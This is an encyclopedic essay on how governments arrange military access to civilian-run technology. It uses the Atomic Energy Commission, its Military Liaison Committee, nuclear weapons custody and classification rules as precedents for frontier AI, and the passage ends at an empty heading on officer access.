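# Military access to frontier AI development under civilian control

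## What military access to civilian research means

Military access to civilian research means the arrangements that let armed forces learn about, test, obtain or use technology developed outside the defence department, whether by a civilian government agency, a university or a private company. Governments have had to make such arrangements for atomic energy, spaceflight and cryptography. The United States is now making them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

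The arrangements are hard to get right because each side has reasonable grounds for not giving the other full control. Defence officials worry about relying on an outsider who can withhold or change the technology. In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system those agencies rely on.

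People on the civilian side worry that military secrecy and priorities will take over the work. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense will judge private AI models against a classified benchmark, and that developers without a security clearance may never learn how their own models scored. The last point is a guess, because the order she criticises, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), allows officials to share results with developers "as appropriate", which could mean they share a lot or very little.

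### Two meanings of civilian control

The phrase "civilian control" causes much confusion in this field. In constitutional law it usually means that elected civilians command the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress, Civilian Control of the Military, and Nonpartisanship* (2020) recounts that the founders of the United States feared standing armies, partly because Oliver Cromwell had used his to disband the English Parliament in 1653. They made the elected President commander-in-chief and gave Congress the power to raise and fund armies, with each army appropriation limited to two years. Armed forces strong enough to defend a society are still strong enough to threaten it. Harry Truman described this kind of control in his memoir, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Civilian Control Is A Fundamental Part of Our Norms and Constitution*, when he wrote that elected officials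 make policy and generals and admirals do not.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to develop both the bomb and peaceful uses of the atom. Here "civilian control" means that a civilian body runs the research. Congress had first considered a bill that the Army helped to draft, but rejected it for giving the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in an online collection of documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons. The President would have remained commander-in-chief under either bill, so the dispute was over who would run the laboratories and factories. The two top posts in the Army's bill were intended for civilians, but the bill stalled in the Senate because some of its provisions looked like back doors to continued military influence,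 according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

From here on, "civilian control" means that a body outside the defence department has authority over a technology. Command of the armed forces by elected civilians is called "civilian control of the military".

The distinction matters most for officials who work for the defence side but are civilians or answer to civilians. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects government communications. A Department of Defense directive, *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010), places it under the authority of the Secretary of Defense and designates it a combat support agency. The Secretary must come from civilian life and is, with the President, one of only two civilians in the military chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Position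 of Secretary of Defense* (2021). Civilians therefore command the NSA, but it is still a defence agency. A serving general, Joshua Rudd, leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, as The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* notes. The NSA is a mixed case, because it also serves civilian departments and because the Director of National Intelligence, who sits outside the Department of Defense, sets priorities for part of its budget. But a company that gives the NSA a model is giving it to the defence side.

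The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whom the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a civilian. The U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* provision requires the President to appoint someone from civilian life who has been off active duty as a regular officer for at least seven years. The Under Secretary reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and advises on the department's own research. An agreement that gives this official a say over a civilian laboratory therefore gives the defence department a say, even though the official is a civilian. A civilian agency can also do military work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it made nuclear bombs.

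### The levers

A defence department can shape research that it does not run. Governments have used eight methods to do this, in varying combinations.

- Information rights: the civilian body has a duty to tell the defence side what it is doing. In the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), legislators obliged the Commission to keep a committee from the War and Navy Departments fully informed about military applications.
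- Consultation: the civilian body must hear the defence side out, but may then do as it thinks best. The Commission had to consult the same committee on the manufacture and storage of bombs, for example.
- Seats on a board: the defence side takes part in the decision itself. The Department of Defense has one of the six regular seats on the panel that hears appeals about secrecy under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the general American rules on classified information.
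- Appeal to a higher authority: an unhappy department can take a disagreement up a set path, usually to the President. In 1946 Congress gave the Secretaries of War and the Navy such a path and made the President's decision final.
- Classification: officials declare information secret and so limit who may work with it. In atomic energy a whole class of information, Restricted Data, is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it.
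- Funding: the department that pays can choose which questions researchers work on, and can stop paying. The Department of Defense is the largest funder of federal research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).
- Custody: physical possession of the finished product, as distinct from the authority to order its use. From the Eisenhower administration onward the armed forces held nearly every American nuclear weapon, as The President and the Bomb records, but could not use one without the President's authority.
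- Contract terms: conditions that a supplier accepts in return for the sale. NSPM-11 instructs officials to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with AI companies that repeatedly act against the policies in the memorandum, as Mondaq reports.

A single means of influence may be of little use on its own. A department with a right of appeal but no right to information cannot object to a decision it has never heard of, and even a fully informed department needs somewhere to take a complaint. Procedural details also affect the outcome. If the appeals panel rules that a document should be public and the head of the agency that classified it appeals to the President, the document stays classified under Executive Order 13526 until the President decides. An agency that wants secrecy therefore loses nothing if the appeal is slow.

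### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance does not by itself give a person access to classified information. The clearance is an agency's finding that the person is eligible for access, normally made after a background investigation. Executive Order 13526 also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that officials have determined that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

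Need-to-know probably matters more than clearance in disputes between agencies, because officials have discretion in deciding who needs to know. They can deny an engineer at a civilian agency or an AI company access to the classified test that her own system failed, even if she holds a Top Secret clearance, if they decide that her work does not require it.

Once information is inside the government, though, it moves fairly easily. An agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the originator if the recipients meet the three conditions and the originator has not marked the document as requiring permission. The Department of Defense counts as one agency for this purpose, except for information about intelligence sources and methods. A civilian agency that briefs one defence office should therefore expect the contents to reach others.

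These rules give the government no right to privately held knowledge. Officials may classify only information that the United States government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Even a general with every clearance has no right under the order to read a company's unpublished research. Atomic energy and patents have separate rules that reach further.

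### What sets frontier AI apart

A small number of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the frontier models. To train one, a company feeds an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other data through a program that makes predictions, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the predictions improve. These learned numbers, called the model weights, take huge amounts of computing power to find, but they are then stored as an ordinary, though very large, computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses certain requests.

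A company can give the armed forces a copy of a model's weights and keep its own, whereas an agency that gives the Air Force a bomb no longer has it. The company can also keep the only copies and let officials use the model over a network. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) lists some forms this could take, such as using a service that the company hosts or deploying the model in an environment that the government controls. Both are called access, but the second gives the government much more power. A company that hosts the service can change the model or cut off the customer, but it has much less scope to do so once a copy is running on a classified network. Where a developer publishes the weights for anyone to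 download, as some do, the question of custody hardly arises.

Frontier AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it with lasers, sensors and avionics, which are dual-use too. A government can often write a specification that separates the military version of such hardware from the civilian one. A frontier model is harder to divide because training on text and code produces a general ability to read, write and program, and the user's request determines what that ability is used for.

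Some of the uses American agencies plan for AI have close civilian equivalents. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that help them draft and edit their judgments and sort incoming material, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). A bank or a law firm might want the same help. In the spring of 2026, the NSA and Cyber Command set up a joint task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The Decoder reported that the immediate trigger was the arrival of models that can find security flaws in software faster than the best human hackers. That skill has civilian uses too, since a hospital's security staff can search for a flaw to fix in exactly the same way as an intruder searches for a way in. A rule that gave the armed forces access only to the military part of a frontier model would therefore cover very little.

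The larger difference from the past is who owns the technology. In 1946 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Two parts of the same government then had to settle questions of access, and the President could overrule either. The President has no such authority over a private company. Frontier developers own their models' weights, and the government needs a statute, a contract or the company's agreement to get access to them. Executive Order 14409 relies on agreement. Its scheme for testing models before release is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

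This testing may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies aware of that may feel less free to refuse testing.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to arrangements for military access to atomic bombs, satellites, ciphers and AI models, though these technologies have little in common.

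1. What may the defence side know? Much depends on whether the civilian body must volunteer information or only answer when asked, and on who decides that a subject has a military side at all.
2. What may it demand? A right to request a piece of research, a test or a product is weaker than a right to receive it.
3. Who settles a dispute? It also matters which side gets its way while the dispute is pending.
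4. Who decides what is secret? An official with that power can shut out a rival agency as well as a foreign spy.
5. Who has custody of the finished product? The holder need not be the person who may order its use, and in the case of model weights there may be several holders at once.

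## The Atomic Energy Commission and its Military Liaison Committee

During the Second World War, the Army ran the American atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. In 1946 Congress gave the peacetime programme to the Atomic Energy Commission and created a Military Liaison Committee, through which the Commission and the armed forces were supposed to inform and consult each other.

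### The bills of 1945 and 1946

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the Army's preferred bill in October 1945. Under the bill, a part-time board would have governed the programme, and a full-time administrator and deputy would have run the laboratories and factories. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the bill allowed serving officers to hold both of those posts and to sit on the board. A later President could therefore have put generals in charge without changing the law.

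The Army had a decent case. It had just built the bomb in about three years, and nobody else had run anything like it. Atomic energy's only proven large-scale use was as a weapon, and the people who would have to use that weapon needed to know how many bombs there were, whether they worked and how quickly they could reach an airfield. Some leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supported the bill at first, partly because they wanted a law quickly.

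People opposed Army control of atomic energy for several reasons. Byron Miller recalled in a 1948 article, quoted in the Department of Defense's history, that many people saw a simple choice between war and peace. Many scientists had a more practical objection. They expected military managers to keep making arbitrary decisions about work the managers did not understand and showed little interest in understanding. A few people objected on constitutional grounds that armed forces trained to obey would not respond enough to the public. Supporters of a civilian agency also thought it would look better abroad. The scientists' objection probably deserved the most weight, because the laboratories were useless without them and many were already leaving for universities.

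Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, introduced in December 1945, met these objections with a commission of full-time civilians. It gave the armed forces very little say, which became its weak point. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, proposed the compromise in March 1946. He accepted a civilian Commission but wanted a committee of military representatives to watch over it. He said he would not be satisfied if either that committee or the congressional one found "a single closed door".

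Vandenberg's first draft gave the committee the right to be consulted on anything it considered relevant to the common defence and security. Critics objected that this could cover nearly everything the Commission did, since a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. After widespread public protest, Vandenberg narrowed the wording to "military applications", and the amended bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

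### What the clause required

The U.S. Congress set out the whole arrangement in one paragraph of the Act, section 2(c). The Secretaries of War and the Navy appointed as many committee members as they wanted from their own departments. The Commission had no say in the appointments, and the Senate did not confirm them.

The Commission had to "advise and consult" with the committee on all matters that the committee "deems to relate to military applications". Congress specified that these included developing, making, using and storing bombs; allocating fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to military research; and controlling information about atomic weapons. The word "deems" let the committee decide for itself whether a subject was military, so the Commission could not avoid consultation by calling a project civilian. But once it had consulted,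 the Commission could go ahead without the committee's agreement.

The Commission had to keep the committee "fully informed" of all matters before it that the committee deemed military, and the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed of all the atomic energy activities of the War and Navy Departments. On paper the committee's duty was wider, because it had no exception for subjects that either side thought irrelevant. The committee could deem a project military only if it already knew about it, so in practice the clause depended on the Commission volunteering more than the minimum.

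The committee could also make written recommendations whenever it saw fit. Congress did not oblige the Commission to accept them, or even to answer. If the committee remained unhappy, it had an appeal route:

1. The committee concludes that something the Commission has done, proposes to do or has failed to do is adverse to the responsibilities of the War or Navy Department under the Constitution, laws and treaties.
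2. It refers the matter to the two Secretaries.
3. If either Secretary agrees, he may take it to the President.
4. The President decides, and his decision is final.

A single Secretary could appeal, so the Army could not block a Navy complaint. Because the law covered "failure to act", the committee could also complain about a bomb the Commission was declining to build. However, Congress set no deadlines and did not require the Commission to stop work while an appeal was pending. It also gave the Commission no matching right to appeal against the armed forces, though the chairman could always ask to see the President.

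Two other provisions mattered at least as much as the committee. The director of the Commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. The Commission chose him, and the Act protected his rank and raised his military pay to the civilian salary of $14,000. He therefore worked for the civilian Commission, while the officers on the liaison committee worked for their own departments.

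The other provision gave the Commission custody of the bombs but let the President end it by order. Section 9 required the President to transfer all atomic weapons and their parts to the Commission. Section 6 required him to approve weapons production at least once a year, and allowed him to order the Commission to hand bombs over to the Army or Navy for whatever purpose he thought the country's defence required. He could also authorise the forces to make atomic weapons themselves.

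### The committee at work

General Lewis Brereton chaired the first committee of six officers, which included Groves. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history of these years, describes a poor start. The commissioners spent the first months of 1947 fighting for Senate confirmation and dealing with security scares, and the Commission and the committee did not meet regularly until April.

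The Commission and the committee soon quarrelled over access to Restricted Data, the legal category of atomic secrets, which the committee wanted opened to many more military personnel. The officers felt that the commissioners regarded their control of atomic information as a sacred trust that came before even military needs. The commissioners could not see why thousands of soldiers needed clearance. They eventually agreed to accept clearances issued by the armed forces if the background investigations met the Commission's standards, but kept arguing about how many people should be cleared.

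The civilians also had complaints. In November 1947 David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told a member of the committee that nobody had informed the Commission about a forthcoming training exercise with nuclear weapons, so it had no chance to send observers. The organisers were the Air Force and the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint organisation under Groves that trained military teams to assemble bombs. The committee had a statutory duty to report this kind of activity. It could not easily claim ignorance, because Groves was a member and also commanded the Special Weapons Project.

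The channel did work when one side had a specific request. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, pointed out that nobody seemed to be monitoring the atmosphere for radioactive traces of a foreign atomic test. His assistant found that many government organisations were interested in such monitoring but none was responsible for it. The civilians had to push the armed forces to take on this military work. The Commission made a formal request to the liaison committee in June, Strauss lobbied the heads of the armed forces in September, and the Air Force got the job. Two years later the United States detected the first Soviet atomic explosion.

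Officers inside the Commission could also settle disputes that the two bodies could not. At Sandia Base in New Mexico, where civilian and military teams assembled weapons together, a colonel was personally responsible for the weapon materials. He took orders about them from the Commission's general manager, but his military superior reported to Groves. General James McCormack, the first head of the Division of Military Application, wanted a short order that would make the site workable without deciding the principle of custody. In August 1947 the committee refused to drop the custody question, and Groves suggested asking the President to give all the weapons to the armed forces. McCormack's deputy, Navy captain James Russell, then offered to draft a joint order with Groves. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the two men agreed on a text the next day, and it worked well.

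In 1948 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, reorganised the committee under a new charter, with a civilian chairman and two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. He wanted Donald Carpenter, a vice-president of the Remington Arms Company, as chairman. Carpenter was sensitive about the label "merchant of death" and would promise only six months. He gave in after Forrestal sent a colonel to Delaware to brief him secretly on the military situation in Europe. Carpenter insisted that every member have authority to speak for his service, because he did not want the services to keep using the committee to argue their own cases.

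The committee still represented the defence side under a civilian chairman, because Carpenter was also Forrestal's deputy for atomic energy. The two jobs stayed together for decades. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee in the early 1970s, told a U.S. congressional hearing that he was both its statutory chairman and assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy. But Carpenter was a more tactful representative, and that helped. He told the Commission that any proposal to the President should come from both sides jointly, and he asked Oppenheimer to lead a panel that would write long-range objectives for both.

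### Who should hold the bombs

The two sides' longest dispute was over custody. In September 1947 Brereton asked the Army and Navy Secretaries to support transferring the stockpile to the armed forces. The Navy offered its support, while General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, preferred an agreement that recognised both points of view. Under section 2(c) the Navy Secretary's support would have been enough to take a formal complaint to the President, but nobody did. In November Brereton instead wrote to the Commission, arguing that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them, and asking for its formal opinion.

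The two sides argued their cases at Sandia and Los Alamos in May 1948. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, argued for the Commission on technical grounds. He said the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection, and that skilled inspectors would notice ways to improve the design, which he thought military technicians could not learn to do. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, replied that weapons had to be available in an emergency under a single command, and that men who might have to use a bomb in battle should already have handled, assembled and repaired one.

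Carpenter thought he saw a compromise in which the armed forces would take custody of the weapons and the Commission's scientists could inspect them to improve designs. He had Nichols draft a joint recommendation to the President. Lilienthal refused to agree to it at a special meeting in June, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas.

Forrestal then took the request to President Truman on 21 July 1948, about four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) lists Forrestal's four arguments: divided control risked confusion and delay in a surprise attack, troops needed to be familiar with a weapon before using it, the armed forces could disperse the bombs to places from which they could be delivered quickly, and military experience would improve later designs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff,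 the heads of the armed services, unanimously agreed, as did the three service secretaries.

Lilienthal had technical arguments in a letter but chose not to read them out. According to his own notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), he told Truman that the real issue was broad policy, which the President should decide as the country's chief magistrate as well as its military commander. He pointed out that the law already let Truman transfer weapons whenever he judged an emergency required it. Forrestal's diary, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), gives a similar account of the argument and records Truman's answer that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

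The Secretary of the Air Force did not help the military's case when he compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," Truman replied, according to Lilienthal's diary. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request. His formal letter cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. Forrestal understood from Truman that the president might reconsider the question after the November election.

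Forrestal did not need the Act's special appeal procedure, because he asked for an executive order transferring the bombs, which the President could issue under section 6 whether or not the Commission had done anything wrong. The dispute still resembled an appeal, since the committee and the Commission had deadlocked and the matter had gone up through the defence leadership to the President. The Commission won, although every military leader with a formal say opposed it. The main reason seems to be that Truman shared Lilienthal's view of the bomb.

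The Commission's victory was incomplete. The two sides worked out plans for an emergency transfer, and the armed forces trained more technicians. By 1950 one permanent storage site had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under the Commission's supervision. The Department of Defense's history records that the Commission did not have the staff to do this work alone and had no plan for any other arrangement. The military's role greatly weakened Bradbury's argument that soldiers could not look after the weapons.

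The first transfers for operational use came in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began. The Joint Chiefs wanted to store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, so that only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic in a crisis. Robert LeBaron, then chairman of the liaison committee, persuaded the commissioners to support the request. The Secretary of Defense and the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, together took it to Truman, who approved it. This was probably the custody decision in which the committee came closest to working as Vandenberg had hoped.

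The following spring, the Joint Chiefs asked Truman directly for a small number of complete weapons. Dean somehow heard about the request and telephoned the White House, but by the time Truman saw him on 6 April 1951, the President had already decided to approve it. The weapons went to an Air Force unit on Guam in June. Again nobody used the statutory appeal, and this time the defence side also bypassed the Commission. Dean considered this the end of the Commission's civilian responsibility for that part of the stockpile, according to an official summary attached to a 1961 White House memo, Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

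The liaison committee seems to have mattered little in the 1951 decision. That spring, the committee and the Commission jointly proposed giving the armed forces nuclear cores to match the bomb casings already overseas, but the Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as "untimely". The Chiefs could block a proposal that the Commission and the committee both supported, and could get their own request approved without going through the committee.

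In September 1952 Truman approved principles giving the Department of Defense custody of all weapons overseas and of as many at home as military readiness required. The department would state how many weapons it needed, the Commission would propose production rates based on its capacity, and the President would decide. President Eisenhower released more nuclear cores to the military in 1953. The Commission kept formal custody of the most powerful dispersed weapons for part of the 1950s, but a 1956 agreement let it do so by designating military officers as its custodians. According to Belk's summary, presidential directives had left the Commission with less than a tenth of the stockpile by fiscal year 1961.

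### The hydrogen bomb decision

The second major dispute was about what to build. In May 1949 the liaison committee's chairman demanded that the Commission build many more atomic bombs. Lilienthal thought the figures arbitrary and unsupported by any serious military or political analysis. Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, which was supposed to let the State Department and the Commission examine the military's reasoning. Lilienthal came to believe that Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor as Secretary of Defense, had no intention of letting them. The committee's draft report recommended a substantial increase, and the news in September that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb made the increase very hard to resist.

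The Soviet test also revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of civilian scientists under Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949 and unanimously advised against a crash programme. Most members thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the United States to ask other nations to pledge not to develop it.

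The scientists had military as well as moral arguments against the hydrogen bomb. They thought that ordinary atomic bombs could deter or answer a Soviet attack, that the reactors needed for the new weapon would produce less plutonium for atomic bombs, and that nobody yet knew how to make it work. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union might build one whatever Americans did, and that a President facing an enemy with a monopoly of hydrogen bombs would be in a terrible position. The dispute depended heavily on whether American restraint could influence Soviet behaviour, a question on which neither the scientists nor the generals had special knowledge.

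Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, advised Truman against going ahead. Strauss disagreed and lobbied hard for the bomb. In November the President appointed another special committee, made up of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. The defence side formally had one of the three seats, but in January 1950 Johnson sent a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs in favour of the bomb straight to Truman, without waiting for the committee. On 31 January the three men met the President for a few minutes. Lilienthal explained his reservations, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and he then directed the Commission to continue work on it.

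The appeal in section 2(c) again played no part, because the Commission had referred the question to the President and the liaison committee had no final refusal to appeal against. The defence side got what it wanted, with help from Strauss inside the Commission and from McMahon, the main author of civilian control. McMahon by now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and fiercely supported the weapon. Hewlett and Duncan list "the military-Congressional alliance" among the topics of their chapter on the decision.

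The liaison committee became more important in the weeks that followed. In February, after news that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, General Herbert Loper, a committee member, wrote an alarming estimate of what Soviet scientists might already have achieved. Johnson used it to ask for an all-out effort. Truman sent the request back to his special committee and approved preparations for production in March, after Lilienthal had left office.

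Civilian control made some difference. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had an official place in the debate because Congress had created a civilian advisory committee for the Commission, and Truman heard their case before he rejected it. But the Commission had no independent way to test military claims about how many weapons the country needed, or how soon.

### How historians have judged it

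Hewlett and Duncan write that suspicions and recriminations crippled the committee's relations with the Commission in its first year. They give Carpenter and Nichols much of the credit for the improvement in 1948. Their book mainly describes a steady drift from hopes for peaceful atomic energy towards a programme dominated by weapons. On that account, better liaison mostly helped the Commission meet military demands more efficiently. Wellerstein puts more emphasis on Truman, whose horror at having used the bomb made him reluctant to let the armed forces hold it.

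The official history warrants some caution. Its preface says that the Commission required no changes except the removal of classified information. But a note on Hewlett and Duncan at The President and the Bomb calls Hewlett's histories a "first draft" and reports that, by his own account, Commission officials could modify them. The Department of Defense's history, if anything, slants the other way, since it comes from the office that wanted the weapons. The two histories agree closely on what happened in the custody dispute, so the basic narrative is fairly secure.

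The personal explanation fits the evidence on the big decisions better than any reading of section 2(c). Between July 1948 and April 1951, the clause changed little and the same President was in office. War in Korea and a Soviet bomb changed his mind, and neither the committee nor the Commission had much control over that. The committee had more influence on smaller matters, because the President was not going to settle questions such as how many soldiers needed clearances.

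### The Nuclear Weapons Council

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the weapons laboratories and factories eventually passed to the Department of Energy. The liaison committee continued until November 1986, when Congress replaced it with the Nuclear Weapons Council. The Council originally had three members: the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior official from the Department of Energy.

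The Council has since grown. The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition chairs it, and its members include the under secretary for policy and the commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The only member from outside the Defense Department is the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the civilian Department of Energy that has designed, built and maintained American nuclear warheads since 2000.

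The Council has more power than the old liaison committee, which could advise the Commission and complain about it. The Council takes decisions on the warhead programme, prepares the annual stockpile plan for the President, and coordinates and approves the NNSA's work on studying, developing, producing and retiring warheads. The civilian agency has a seat on the Council, but the defence members outnumber it.

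Civilians still control the budget. The NNSA's money is part of the Department of Energy's request to Congress, so the Pentagon depends on warheads that another department pays for. Defence officials worry that the Energy Secretary will cut spending on their weapons to protect other programmes, while Energy officials worry that the Pentagon will keep adding requirements if it does not have to pay for them. Congress has given the Council a role in checking whether the NNSA's request is large enough to meet military needs.

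The argument peaked in 2020, when Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then head of the NNSA, wanted roughly $20 billion for the coming fiscal year and White House budget officials favoured about $17.5 billion. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and other Republicans lobbied President Trump, who sided with Gordon-Hagerty. As in 1948, the President settled the matter, but this time the head of the civilian weapons agency and its military customers agreed.

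Inhofe's committee then tried to give the Council much more power over future budget requests before they reached the White House. Dan Brouillette, the Energy Secretary, objected that this would undermine his control of his department's budget, and senators from both parties supported him. The final law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, was a compromise. The Energy Secretary must show the Council the NNSA's proposed budget before sending it to the White House budget office. If the Council finds the budget inadequate, it lists the funding and projects it thinks necessary, and the Secretary must attach this list to the request as an appendix, which Congress also receives.

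The Secretary does not have to adopt the Council's figures, but he can no longer overrule the Council quietly, and members of Congress who want to spend more on warheads now get a list of items to fund. Gordon-Hagerty resigned in November 2020, before she could use the new procedure, after months of friction with Brouillette. Inhofe publicly accused him of forcing her out.

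## Who decides what is secret in atomic energy

By 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission had lost custody of most American nuclear weapons, but it still decided which atomic information people could publish. The Secretary of Energy now has primary authority over most of that information, according to a review from National Academies Press. The main exception is information about the weapons' military use, over which the Department of Defense has an equal say.

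### Secret from birth

Under the general American rules, nothing is secret until an official decides that disclosing it would do harm. Congress reversed this for atomic energy in the 1946 Act, which defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission had decided was safe to publish. An engineer's idea for a better way to enrich uranium is therefore secret before any official has heard of it. People came to call such information "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the Act.

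The definition contains no test of how much damage a disclosure would do. It also does not mention who produced the information, and this omission caused most of the later trouble. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but kept the definition almost unchanged. Under the original Act, people who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. If they intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

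Senator McMahon had proposed much looser rules. His bill of December 1945 let anyone publish basic scientific results, but allowed the Commission to restrict the techniques for achieving them under existing espionage law. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the senators working on the bill grew more cautious in early 1946, after revelations of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. They also thought the Espionage Act too weak to protect technical information. In April they dropped McMahon's distinction between results and techniques and created Restricted Data instead. But they wrote in their report that the secrets were facts of nature, that other nations would discover them, and that keeping them would give only temporary protection.

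### Why civilians held the power to declassify

The senators made the secrecy much stricter but let the civilian Commission decide what could be declassified, and the Military Liaison Committee had no veto. For scientists who had feared Army control, civilian control over declassification was at least an improvement.

The Atomic Energy Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947 and released few of them for more than a year. Under pressure from scientists in its laboratories, it lifted restrictions in August 1948 on mathematics, instruments, and any physical or biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the elements beyond thorium in the periodic table. That still ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists the releases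 over more than half a century. There is no matching list of decisions to make information secret, because it was secret by default.

In 1956 a panel under Robert McKinney recommended that Congress limit born secrecy to nuclear weapons. The ordinary defence classification system would then protect any reactor technology with military uses. The Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, objected that this would take power away from a civilian agency. He said that under the ordinary rules the armed forces could decide for themselves that a reactor they had developed had military applications, and keep it secret.

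Fields was defending his own agency's powers, but he was right about the effect. Because atomic energy information was secret automatically and a civilian decided when to declassify it, the armed forces had less discretion than they would have had under ordinary secrecy. People who wanted less secrecy therefore had reason to disagree with people who wanted less military control.

### The joint rule and Formerly Restricted Data

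The Commission had already given up some of its exclusive control in the 1954 Act. Congress created a joint procedure for information mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, which roughly means how the forces would deploy and use a bomb rather than how engineers design one. The procedure is still in force, with the Department of Energy in the Commission's place. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it works like this:

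1. The Commission and the Department of Defense jointly determine that the data relates primarily to the military use of atomic weapons.
2. They jointly decide whether publishing it would pose an unreasonable risk to the country's defence and security.
3. If they disagree about publication, the President decides.

The first step protects the civilian side. The liaison committee could label a subject military on its own, but under the 1954 rule the defence side needs the Commission to agree to that label before it gets a vote on publication. Congress did not clearly say what happens if the two disagree at that stage, since the President's power to break ties seems to cover only the decision to publish. In any case, the data stays secret until somebody with authority releases it.

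The two agencies can also agree to move information about military use out of the Restricted Data category without publishing it, if both conclude that the ordinary defence classification system can protect it adequately. If either agency refuses, the President has no tie-breaking role and the information remains Restricted Data. Information that is moved is called Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because it is still classified. The government also may not give it to another country without the kind of formal cooperation agreement the Act requires for Restricted Data.

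Until January 2013, weapon-design information could be removed from the Restricted Data category but not put back. Congress then allowed the two agencies to put it back if they agree that the original reason for removing it has gone or diminished, that Restricted Data is the more appropriate protection, and that the change is in the interest of national security. A similar arrangement covers information about foreign atomic programmes, with the Director of National Intelligence taking the place of the Department of Defense.

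### How officers got access

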